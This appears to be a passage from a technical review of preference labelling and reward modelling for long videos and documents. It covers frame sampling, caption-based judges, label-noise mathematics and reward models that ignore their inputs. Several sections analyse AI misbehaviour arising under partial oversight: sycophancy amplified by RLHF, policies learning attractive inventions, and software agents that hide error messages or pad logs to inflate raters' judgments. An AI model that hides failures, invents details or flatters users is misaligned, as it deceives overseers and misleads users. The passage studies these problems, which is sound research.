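A rater who doubts a claim about a long text can search it for a name, but in a video the rater can search only the dialogue, and only if there are subtitles. Suppose the inquiry has a two-hour recording of a board meeting in which the engineer silently hands the chairman an envelope, which takes ten seconds. A rater who watches five seconds of every minute has a 25% chance of seeing some part of the handover, since (10 + 5)/60 = 0.25. To be sure of seeing part of it, the rater can skip no more than ten seconds between five-second looks, which means watching a third of the recording, or 40 minutes.

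### What the model sees

A model takes in a video as a series of still frames. The model trained in *LongVPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses about 256 tokens per frame. At that rate, a two-hour film sampled at one frame per second would take about 1.8 million tokens, so developers usually sample far fewer frames. In *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one of their models at most 128 frames.

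If a developer spreads 128 frames evenly over a two-hour video, the frames are 7,200/128 ≈ 56 seconds apart. The chance that a frame captures an event shorter than that gap is the event's length divided by the gap, so for the 10-second handover it is 10/56, or 18%.

| Frames from a two-hour film | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a ten-second event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 minutes | 1.4% |
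| 128 | 56 seconds | 18% |
| 512 | 14 seconds | 71% |
| 3,600 | 2 seconds | 100% |

A single frame may not be enough to identify an action. A still of two people holding an envelope doesn't show who is giving it to whom. The model needs at least two frames from the same ten seconds to see that, and it can't get them from 128 or even 512 evenly spaced frames. It also can't tell exactly how long things last. With frames 56 seconds apart, something visible in only one of them may have lasted an instant or nearly two minutes. Frames also contain no sound.

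Raters and models therefore often judge from different evidence. In *EgoTools* (2026), five people answered 1,000 questions about first-person videos of tool use. They could jump around and replay the videos, while the models had a fixed number of frames. Such a difference could make preference labels reward guessing. If the rater saw the handover but the policy's frames missed it, the policy could mention the envelope only by guessing, yet the rater might prefer that answer. Showing raters only the policy's frames would prevent this, but then they couldn't catch false statements about what happened between frames.

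### Captions in place of the video

A caption turns the video into text that a language model can judge cheaply. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, used captions to train the video model LLaVA-Hound. They had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, write a detailed caption for each of 900,000 videos from ten evenly spaced frames. ChatGPT then wrote questions and reference answers based on some of the captions.

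The model in training wrote six answers to each of 20,000 of these questions. ChatGPT read each answer along with the question, the reference answer and the caption, wrote an explanation, and gave a score from 1 to 5. The researchers paired an answer that scored at least 3 with one that scored less, and dropped questions where all six answers scored at least 3 or all six scored less. That left about 17,000 pairs for DPO. The scoring cost less than $20, not counting the captions, whereas an earlier project had paid $3,000 for 10,000 human judgments.

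To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4V judge 490 pairs of answers from the video frames instead of the captions. Excluding ties, it preferred the same answer as ChatGPT in just over 70% of pairs. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.47. These figures measure how often the models agree, not whether the labels are correct. GPT-4V had also written the captions, so if it misread a frame both when captioning and when judging, both judges could make the same mistake.

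Training on the pairs raised average accuracy on three sets of video questions from 62.7% to 70.8%. ChatGPT marked these answers too, and the trained model's score ranged from 70.8% to 82.0% depending on the version used. The ranking of the models was fairly stable across versions, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The videos were also short, with an average of 15 seconds in one of the three sets, according to a comparison in *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024).

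With a long video, a caption is much more likely to leave out something that matters. Suppose one answer about the board meeting correctly says that the engineer gave the chairman an envelope, and another says that no documents changed hands. If the captioning model worked from 128 frames, there is an 82% chance that none of them showed the handover. If none did, the caption gives the judge no evidence for the first answer or against the second, so the judge will probably treat the envelope as an invention.

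The policy's frames may have shown the handover. If the policy received 512 frames, including the 128 used for the caption, there is a 53% chance that its frames showed the handover and the caption's did not. The label would then penalize the policy for correctly reporting what its frames showed.

Captions can also obscure who or what is in a scene. Chandrasegaran and colleagues worked with human-written narrations of everyday activities, where different narrators described the same video. One narrator might call a dishwasher a "plate rack", and the same person could be called an "adult", "man Y" or a "teenager". A judge with only the narrations might count three people instead of one.

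The same researchers tested how well models answer five-option questions about videos of 20 to 120 minutes. One system captioned every minute of video and had GPT-4 answer from the captions. Gemini 1.5 Pro received one frame for every two seconds of video.

| Questions | GPT-4 without captions | GPT-4 with captions | Gemini 1.5 Pro with frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.6% | 25.7% | 37.3% |
| Key events or objects | 22.7% | 40.5% | 56.4% |
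| What happened right after a given event | 15.2% | 20.0% | 33.6% |
| How much time passed between two events | 20.6% | 20.2% | 19.7% |

Captions helped GPT-4 with the main events, but it did no better than chance on what happened next. The gap between the last two columns may partly reflect differences between the models. Neither model did better than chance on elapsed time, so switching from captions to frames alone would not have made those labels reliable.

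For films, a screenplay may be a better substitute. *LF-VideoQA* (2026) describes a model that checks gold answers against the screenplay one claim at a time, like the claim checkers for novels. The model reads some scenes in full and a one-line summary of every scene. It is allowed to use the summaries to check the order of events or who was present, but not to decide what a character believes. It then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed. A screenplay would probably include the envelope if it mattered to the plot, but recordings of meetings and most other long videos have no screenplay.

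### Answers from the right and wrong parts of a video

Li and colleagues create preference labels by controlling which frames the model sees when it writes each answer. Their method, Temporal Preference Optimization, works as follows:

1. Choose a segment of a video. An image model captions its frames, and GPT-4o-mini writes questions from the captions.
2. Have the video model answer a question from the frames of that segment. This is the preferred answer.
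3. Have the same model answer again, either from frames elsewhere in the video or from only some of the segment's frames. This is the rejected answer.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini remove bad pairs, then train the model on the rest with DPO.

The version with some of the frames missing provides labels about omissions without anyone watching the video, because the researchers know which answer had less evidence behind it. In one example, the task is to describe an exercise routine. The answer based on all the relevant frames lists five exercises, while the one based on fewer frames leaves most of them out.

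More evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer, though. The model can misread the right frames or guess correctly from the wrong ones. The filter in the fourth step is meant to catch such cases, but its model, GPT-4o-mini, receives only the captions of the chosen segment, the question and the two answers, so it has the same weakness as LLaVA-Hound's judge. If the preferred answer correctly mentions something the captions lack, the filter may discard the pair.

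The researchers trained LongVA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs and tested it on three collections of video questions. The videos averaged about 8 minutes in LongVideoBench, 11 in MLVU and 17 in Video-MME.

| Training | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| LLaVA-Hound's method on the same source videos | 52.6 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
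| Pairs from right and wrong frames, unfiltered | 52.5 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
| Pairs from right and wrong frames, filtered | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Filtering roughly doubled the gains, which suggests that many of the unfiltered pairs were wrong or unhelpful. Li and colleagues report no human check of the remaining pairs. On the longest videos in Video-MME, which average 40 minutes, the gain was only 1.2 points.

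The filter would miss some errors that are apparent only from the whole video. Suppose the question is how many times the engineer speaks, and he speaks twice in the chosen segment and three times elsewhere. The preferred answer, "twice", is supported by the segment's captions, while the rejected answer, "three times", is based on the other frames. He speaks five times in all, so the label favors the answer that is further from the truth. Labels based on selected passages of text fail in the same way when the selection misses something relevant.

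### One clip among distractors

Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by building their long videos from unrelated clips. They pick one short clip as the anchor, and the model writes a question about it and the preferred answer. The model produces the rejected answer by answering the same question from a different clip. They then join the anchor and several other clips into one long video, placing the anchor at a random position because the model tended to overlook material in the middle.

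The DPO score also needed a change. The original model, whose probabilities serve as the baseline π₀, handled long videos badly, so Huang and colleagues showed it only the anchor:

r(y) = β log[π(y | long video) / π₀(y | anchor clip)]

Giving both models the whole video produced worse results and took longer to train.

These labels are reliable only if no other clip could answer the question, so the researchers removed any clip whose images were too similar to the anchor's. When they instead added a similar clip, scores on three benchmarks fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points. This problem comes up constantly in real films, which keep returning to the same people and rooms.

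The second stage therefore uses real long videos. The model captions one scene at a time, with the captions of earlier scenes as context, much as the model in a summary tree could be given earlier summaries. A language model reads all the captions, writes a question that takes several scenes to answer, and lists those scenes. The video model writes the rejected answer from only some of the listed scenes or from irrelevant ones. For the preferred answer, the paper states in one place that the model is given the full video and in another that it is given only the listed scenes. If it is given only the listed scenes, the preferred answer would miss any relevant scene that the language model failed to list.

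If an event is missing from the captions, the language model is unlikely to write a question about it. The policy then gets no label for that event, which is less harmful than the wrong label it could get from LLaVA-Hound's method. But the policy would get little training on whatever the captions tend to leave out.

The two stages used 10,000 and 6,000 examples, with no human labels. The table shows accuracy for InternVL2.5, a model with 8 billion parameters. The trained versions received up to 512 frames per video.

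| Benchmark | Average video length | Untrained, 64 frames | Untrained, 512 frames | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench | 68 minutes | 43.2 | 45.2 | 49.4 | 50.1 |
| LongVideoBench | 8 minutes | 60.0 | 62.7 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| MLVU | 11 minutes | 68.9 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Video-MME, no subtitles | 17 minutes | 64.2 | 61.1 | 64.2 | 64.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the artificial videos in the first stage. The questions across scenes added between 0.4 and 1.2 points, and the researchers report no error bars. On Video-MME, extra frames had made the untrained model worse, so the final model was only 0.4 points better than the untrained one with 64 frames. On the other three benchmarks, the final model beat the untrained one with either number of frames.

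Huang and colleagues don't report a human check of their labels either. The benchmark gains are only indirect evidence that the labels are accurate, because the experiments with long text showed that inaccurate labels can also improve a model. Questions with a fixed correct answer also don't test whether a model's summary of a film includes the right events.

### People who watch the whole video

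People can judge long videos accurately if they have time to watch them. Chandrasegaran and colleagues had three experts answer 213 of their five-option questions about 14 videos totalling 11.2 hours. The experts got 85.0% right. In *Perception Test 2024*, Heyward, Carreira and colleagues (2024) wrote 70 questions about ten videos of city walks, each at least an hour long. The questions need more than a single frame or very short clip to answer, and one required counting events spread over more than 30 minutes. People answered 99.64% correctly.

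The difference may come partly from the questions. Heyward and colleagues selected theirs by hand, whereas GPT-4 drafted most of HourVideo's. People spent over 800 hours choosing videos and correcting questions for HourVideo, but its researchers warn that some inconsistencies may remain. The experts' 15% error rate could therefore partly reflect mistakes in the answer key.

Watching a long video takes time, but a person can answer several questions from one viewing. In Heyward and colleagues' test, a set of 27 questions took 3 hours and 50 minutes on average, or 8.5 minutes per question.

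Some people have already watched a film for pleasure, just as the readers Kim and colleagues recruited had already read the novels. Annotators for *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) were instructed to write pairs of claims about a film that differ in one detail, such as whether the first bomb exploded in a bus or an aquarium. They also mark whether a pair depends on one scene, several scenes or the whole film. Each pair could serve as a preference label with a known correct side, though real answers from a policy rarely differ in only one detail.

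### Preference labels for video are scarce

Human preference labels on long videos are very rare. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models and model judges on 1,563 pairs of answers. Three annotators voted on which answer was better for 634 of the pairs, 283 about open-ended descriptions and questions and 351 about safety. For the other pairs, the correct answer determined the label. The benchmark excludes videos longer than ten minutes, and only 102 of its 1,482 videos last longer than five minutes.

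GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate judge tested, agreed with the annotators on 74.6% of the 283 open-ended pairs. More frames helped some judges but not others. Increasing the number of frames from 1 to 64 raised the overall accuracy of LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained to judge answers, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but hardly changed that of another judge.

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,100 response pairs, 445 of them about long videos. In each pair, the response that reaches the right answer is labelled as preferred over the one that doesn't. A model can reach the right answer by guessing, so three people also checked whether the reasoning fitted the answer. They discarded 350 of 2,450 candidate pairs. On the long-video pairs, the best model, Seed1.6-VL-Thinking, picked the correct response 69.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 63.0%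 of the time.

Wei and colleagues also built 35,000 training pairs automatically from questions with known answers. Training a reward model on these alone raised its accuracy on general video pairs from 51.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it on long-video pairs from 57.1% to 51.7%. Adding 210,000 pairs about still images raised long-video accuracy to 62.2%. With only 445 test pairs, each long-video figure has a margin of error of four to five points, so the drop may be partly chance. Still, a reward model that improves on video in general may not improve on long video.

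Wei and colleagues blame the shortage of good video preference data on the cost of annotation. That cost is high for a university group but modest for a large developer. At 8.5 minutes per label and the $18 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their readers, 16,000 labels would take about 2,300 hours and cost $41,000. Comparing two answers would take longer than choosing an option. The responses in Wei and colleagues' benchmark average over 1,100 tokens, so reading a pair takes about seven minutes, which would bring the total to about $76,000. If every label needed a new hour-long video, just watching the videos would cost about $290,000.

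## Which labelling errors a reward model learns

All the methods described so far produce some wrong labels, whether raters read excerpts, follow a model's verdict or watch a few clips. Random errors mostly cancel out over many labels, but if the errors tend to favor one kind of answer, the reward model learns to favor it too, and collecting more labels the same way strengthens that bias.

### Random flips

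Suppose careful raters would prefer answer a to answer b with probability p, and each label then flips with probability e, perhaps because raters click the wrong button. A label favors a if the rater preferred a and the label did not flip, or if the rater preferred b and it did:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.74. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the order survives:

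observed preference − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

If e is below one half, the answer that most careful raters prefer still gets most of the labels. In this example, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 but keeps its sign.

Flips do raise the number of labels a developer needs to establish the order. For a nearly even pair, the number grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at e = 0.2 and 25 at e = 0.4.

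Several experiments have flipped labels on purpose to measure the damage that labelling errors do. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained reward models on public collections of dialogues and Reddit summaries. A small model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, and GPT-5 compared the answer that the reward model scored highest with the small model's ordinary answer. The table shows how often the reward model's choice won.

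| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, dialogues | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 1.7B, dialogues | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

The original labels already contained errors, so the true error rates were higher than the column headings show. In the third row, flipping 40% of the labels made the reward model worse than useless. Flipping 20% lowered the scores of policies trained by DPO by 5.0 to 8.5 points.

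A developer who knows e can reverse the formula to get (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. Wang and colleagues built this kind of correction into the loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the correction raised all four win rates by 3 to 14 points.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The researchers call this robust, but guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it leaves about 55%, which is five points above chance. As the derivation predicts, flipping labels moved the models' predicted preferences towards 50% without reversing them.

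Accuracy on held-out labels can also hide the damage from random label errors. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), flipping 10% of labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at 16% flips for that model and at 33% for a larger one. The small model also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Random errors therefore do some harm, because the model learns less about quality from the labels and may rely more on other features.

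### When some differences are harder to see

The derivation assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that, in practice, raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. These uneven error rates are a problem for the reward model even if most raters label each pair correctly.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs of answers that are hard to compare because they are close in quality from pairs that are hard to compare because the difference is hidden. Raters split almost evenly in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model fits both as a small difference in quality. On long inputs, many differences are large but hidden.

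Xing gives an example with three answers that fits the 900-page inquiry report. Summary A is the best because it mentions that the board destroyed the engineer's warning, though few raters find the page that confirms it. Summary B is second best. Summary C gives the wrong date for the warning. B gives the right one, so raters who compare B with C see the contradiction and look it up. A doesn't mention the date. Suppose raters make these choices:

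| Pair | Share of raters who prefer the better summary |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
| B or C | 88% |

The majority is right each time. But a reward model gives each summary a single score, and no three scores can reproduce all three percentages. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit is about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because raters preferred B to C so clearly, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't change this.

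Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 human votes between 32 chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. No single set of scores could fully explain the votes (p = 0.008), but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, so complete reversals were probably uncommon in that data. Long inputs might produce more of them, because raters can see some differences in the answers themselves but can find others only by reading far into the input.

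### Errors that favor one kind of answer

Now suppose that raters compare an honest answer with one that contains an attractive invention, such as a dramatic confrontation that never took place. The percentages here are illustrative. A rater catches the invention with probability f. Raters who catch it prefer the honest answer 95% of the time, and those who don't prefer it 30% of the time, because the other answer is more interesting. The honest answer then wins

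0.95f + 0.30(1 − f) = 0.30 + 0.65f

of all comparisons. This exceeds one half only if f is above 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31.

| Chance of catching the invention | Honest answer wins | Honest answer's score minus the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | −0.55 |
| 20% | 43.0% | −0.28 |
| 31% | 50.2% | +0.01 |
| 50% | 62.5% | +0.51 |

A rater who reads a random 30% of a book falls just short of the threshold, even if a single passage is enough to refute the invented claim.

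More labels make the result worse. At f = 0.2, a majority of 11 independent raters would favor the honest answer 32% of the time. With 101 raters this falls to 8%, and with 1,001 it almost never happens. Developers rarely collect that many labels on one pair, but a reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs combines their labels in much the same way.

The average accuracy of the labels may not reveal the problem. Suppose half the inventions are easy to check, with f = 0.8, and half are hard, with f = 0.1. The honest answer wins 82% of comparisons against the easy ones and 36.5% against the hard ones, so 59% of the labels are right overall. A reward model that can tell the two kinds apart will penalize the easy-to-check inventions and reward the hard-to-check ones.

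Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and patterned errors in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained a model with DPO on dialogue labels after flipping some of them, either at random or in a way that favored shorter answers.

| Share of labels flipped | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips favoring short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |

With the same number of wrong labels, patterned errors left the model barely better than guessing. Accuracy was slightly higher at 20% than at 10% in both columns, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the columns is large. A training method designed to withstand noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO once patterned flips reached 20%. Such methods can't be relied on to correct for labels that consistently favor the wrong kind of answer.

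Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, either on the closest pairs or on the clearest. Flipping labels on the closest pairs erased nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while flipping them on the clearest left most of it intact. This is a problem for long inputs if raters make most of their mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

Some tests of "systematic" error use a much milder kind of error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), raters graded how strongly they preferred an answer, and the systematic error shifted each grade by one level. Reward models trained on the shifted grades did about as well as those trained on the original grades. A shift from "much better" to "better" keeps the order of the answers, so this result doesn't show what happens with labels that rank answers with invented details above accurate ones.

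### What training does with a small bias

Reinforcement learning can make a bad behavior very common even when the preference for it is slight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false beliefs. If raters favor agreeable answers, the reward model can score agreeing with the user above correcting them, and training then makes agreement more frequent. The paper's argument about training applies to any behavior that is overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

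The training objective determines the size of the effect. With reward r and penalty weight β, the best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. In the example above with f = 0.2, the invention raises an answer's score by 0.28. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, this multiplies the odds of an invention by e^5.6, or about 270. A policy that originally put such inventions in 10% of its answers would then put them in 97%.

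If raters caught 35% of the inventions instead of 20%, the honest answer would score 0.11 higher than the one with an invention, and the share of answers with an invention would end at about 1%. These figures are limits that real training may not reach, and they assume that the answers are otherwise equally good. Even so, a modest change in how often raters catch an error can have a large effect.

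*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by modelling two systems that compete to be chosen by an evaluator. The evaluator has some background knowledge but doesn't know the correct answer. A system without access to the relevant information has an incentive to make up a plausible answer, because the evaluator might choose it.

### Apparent and true value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a more general theory of raters who see only part of what happened. Let s stand for the full situation, G(s) for its true value, and o for what the rater observes. The rater doesn't know s, but has a belief B(s|o) about how likely each situation is given the observation. The apparent value of the observation is the average true value under this belief:

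V(o) = sum over all s of B(s|o) × G(s)

The rater prefers observation o to observation o′ with probability sigmoid(V(o) − V(o′)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with apparent values in place of true ones.

Standard training treats the labels as if the rater had seen the whole input. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns the apparent values, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy whose answers have the highest average apparent value. The researchers show that the same applies to DPO.

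For a long document, s would be the document and the answer, and o would be the answer and the part of the document the rater sees. This extends the theory, which Lang and colleagues illustrated with software agents whose raters see only a log. But they do note that evaluating a model's entire behavior and input is taking people more and more time.

The theory defines two kinds of error. Overestimation error is the amount by which an answer's apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent one, or zero. Lang and colleagues then compare a trained policy with the policy that is truly best:

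- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average apparent value are both higher than the best policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its average true value are both lower than the best policy's.

Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. With made-up values, summaries of the inquiry report could show both.

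| Rater | Summary | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Accurate | 6 | 6 |
| Trusting | With an invented confrontation | 4 | 7 |
| Suspicious | Accurate | 6 | 5 |
| Suspicious | With a quotation for every minor claim | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The trusting rater doesn't expect inventions, so the summary with the invented confrontation looks better than the accurate one, an example of deceptive inflation. An omission can have the same effect if the rater assumes that a summary would mention anything as serious as a destroyed warning. A summary that leaves it out then still seems complete, and the board looks innocent.

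The suspicious rater undervalues the accurate summary because it lacks evidence for its claims. A policy can earn a better rating by adding quotations, but these leave less room for important events. In this case of overjustification, the rater judges the new summary correctly, but it is worse than the original.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must appear under three conditions. The situation must completely determine what the rater sees. The policy that training favors must maximize apparent value but not true value, and the policy it is compared with must maximize true value but not apparent value.

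The reason takes only a few lines. For any policy,

average apparent value − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation minus its underestimation. The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. The trained policy must therefore have more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification.

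The first condition holds if a fixed rule picks the excerpt, such as always showing the first chapter. It fails if each rater gets a random excerpt, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that case. The theorem also doesn't give the size of either problem.

In one of the researchers' examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. If the rater thinks a failure is unlikely when no error message appears, training favors hiding the errors. In another, the agent can produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that missing output means the agent skipped a step, training favors the long log. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace hidden errors with long logs.

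However, if a rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about what that implies, apparent and true value are equal on average, even when the rater sees nothing. Real raters can't know the policy this well, and training keeps changing it, so even accurate expectations about how often it invents things may soon be out of date.

Lang and colleagues cite the experiments of Wen and colleagues as evidence that raters with limited time can produce deceptive inflation in practice. Those experiments belong with the cases where the reward model does not read the input.

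### Modelling what the rater saw

If the problem is that training treats apparent values as true ones, a developer could try to account for the rater's belief. Lang and colleagues propose fitting the reward model so that true values, averaged under that belief, explain the labels.

This may not be enough, because different true values can have the same average. Suppose a rater can't check a claim and thinks it equally likely to be true or invented. The labels show that the rater gives the answer an apparent value of 5. Its true value might be 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is invented. It might also be 2 if the claim is true and 8 if it is invented, which would mean the rater prefers inventions. The labels would be identical in both cases, so the developer couldn't distinguish them by collecting more labels, even if the developer knew the rater's belief exactly. Lang and colleagues call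 this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

Some labels from better-informed raters can remove this error. If raters who have checked the claim value the answer at 10 when the claim is true, the answer must be worth 0 when the claim is invented, since the average is 5. The researchers suggest mixing cheap labels from partial views with expensive ones from full views, as Mallen and Belrose did with labels of different quality.

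Lang and colleagues tested their proposal by simulating a rater with a known belief in four versions of the software examples. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that accounted for the rater's belief found it in three. In the fourth, ambiguity remained and the agent still hid its errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

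This is a proof of concept with a handful of possible actions and a simulated rater. Using it with people would require knowing what each rater believes about everything they did not see. A developer can easily record which pages of a book a rater opened, but not what the rater assumed about the other 400 pages. Raters also differ in their beliefs, and nobody forms a belief about every possible version of a book.

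Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the rater's belief cause only small mistakes in the learned values, provided there is no ambiguity. They suggest modelling what raters expect about the features that matter to them, rather than what they expect about entire situations. For a summary, these features might be whether its main events happened and whether it left out anything important. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), develops this idea and proposes how to use it in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) that developers must still specify the beliefs by hand, which does not extend to open-ended tasks.

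### Which errors average out

Errors can average out in two ways. Several raters can vote on the same pair, which corrects mistakes they make independently. A reward model averages over many pairs, which cancels mistakes that are unrelated to anything it can detect in the answers. If all raters see the same misleading excerpt, voting won't help, but the reward model may still be accurate if other excerpts mislead raters in other directions.

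| Error | Does voting on one pair correct it? | Does it cancel out over many pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Mostly | Yes, if it favors no kind of answer |
| Unseen inventions | Only if raters catch them often enough | No, if the inventions make answers more attractive |
| Unseen omissions | Rarely | Partly, but the reward model learns little about coverage |
| Preference for length or confident tone | No | No |
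| Shared reliance on one model's aid | No | Only if the aid's mistakes follow no pattern |

Errors from inattention come closest to random label flips, but they can have a pattern. De Langis and colleagues found that raters often skipped the ends of replies, which could disadvantage answers that make their most important point last. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shifts in raters' state can also bias many labels in the same direction.

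Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal inattention. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of replies, then sometimes presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 cases, and many praised the reply they had rejected.

The effect of an omission that raters don't notice depends on whether both answers share it. If both leave out the destroyed warning, the reward model learns nothing about it. If only one answer mentions the warning, a rater who can't confirm it might think it was invented. Suppose raters prefer that answer 90% of the time when they find the relevant page and 40% of the time when they don't. The reward model then learns to favor mentioning the warning only if raters find the page more than 20% of the time. Raters who each read a random 5% of the report would find it about 5% of the time, so the reward model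 would learn to prefer the omission. These percentages are illustrative, since the experiments above tested flipped labels, not omissions.

A preference for length or a confident tone is likely to matter more as inputs get longer. In Xing's model, limited attention shrinks the effect of true quality on a rater's choice but not the effect of taste:

score difference = attention × difference in quality + difference in appeal

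Suppose answer a is better by 2 points, but answer b sounds more confident, which is worth 0.5 to raters. On a short input with attention at 1, the total is 1 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and raters prefer a 82% of the time. On a long input with attention at 0.1, the total is 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and they prefer a only 43% of the time. The raters' taste for confidence is the same in both cases, but on the long input it outweighs the difference in quality. A reward model can reproduce this taste perfectly, so a good fit to the labels does not rule out the error.

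Help from a model can mislead most raters about the same item, and voting then makes errors more likely instead of correcting them. When the helper model in Jain and colleagues' experiment was wrong, unaided raters were usually right, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were usually wrong.

The reward model is more likely to learn these mistakes if they follow a pattern. Scattered misreadings would mostly cancel out, but if the helper regularly overlooks omissions, the reward model will learn to overlook them too. Using several models as helpers would reduce the problem only where their mistakes differ.

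## When the reward model itself does not read the input

Correct labels can also teach a reward model the wrong lesson if the model doesn't see the input. Suppose developers pay people to read thousands of reports in full, so that every label is right. One label favors "The engineer warned the board in June" over "The engineer warned the board in March." A reward model that is given the report can learn to check the date against it. A model without the report can't learn anything from the date, because June is right in some pairs and March in others, so it can learn only what correct answers have in common.

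Suppose 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones contain a quotation. In 35% of pairs, only the correct answer has a quotation, and in 15%, only the wrong answer does. The reward model then learns to add ln(0.35/0.15) ≈ 0.85 points for a quotation. If it guesses at random on the remaining pairs, it matches 60% of the labels, which is modestly better than chance. But the policy can get those points by putting a quotation in every answer, right or wrong, and the reward model's accuracy then falls to 50%.

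Developers may leave the input out of what a reward model reads, perhaps because it is too long. A reward model can also receive the whole input but learn to score answers without using it.

### Scores that barely depend on the input

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model on Anthropic's public collection of labeled conversations. They deleted more and more of each conversation, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the reward model still gave the right reply the higher score.

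| Share of the conversation deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| First 50% | 71.9% |
| First 90% | 68.5% |
| First 97% | 61.8% |

The reward model kept 84% of its advantage over guessing when given only the last tenth of the conversation. This may be partly because, as the researchers found, the text needed to judge a reply tends to come near the end, where the user makes the latest request. A person might therefore also do well with the last tenth of a conversation, but in a 900-page report the decisive page could be anywhere.

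In another, more direct test, they edited conversations by hand so that a good reply no longer fitted, and the reward model still scored the reply highly. In one case the score even rose, from 2.87 to 2.95. These are only a few selected examples, but developers could run the same check on long inputs. If they rewrote page 812 of the inquiry report so that the board kept the engineer's warning, a summary saying that the board destroyed it should score lower than before.

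Dou and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text contributes to the model's calculations. The conversation received between 5% and 22% of the attention, depending on the layer of the network, and most of the rest went to markers at the boundaries of the text. This is weaker evidence that the model makes little use of the conversation, because the replies received similarly little attention and the marker after the conversation can carry information already extracted from it.

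Reward models for mathematics show a similar pattern. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a reward model pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem. This raised average accuracy on four tests from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they removed the problem from the reward model's input, accuracy was 66.1%, so about four fifths of the gain remained.

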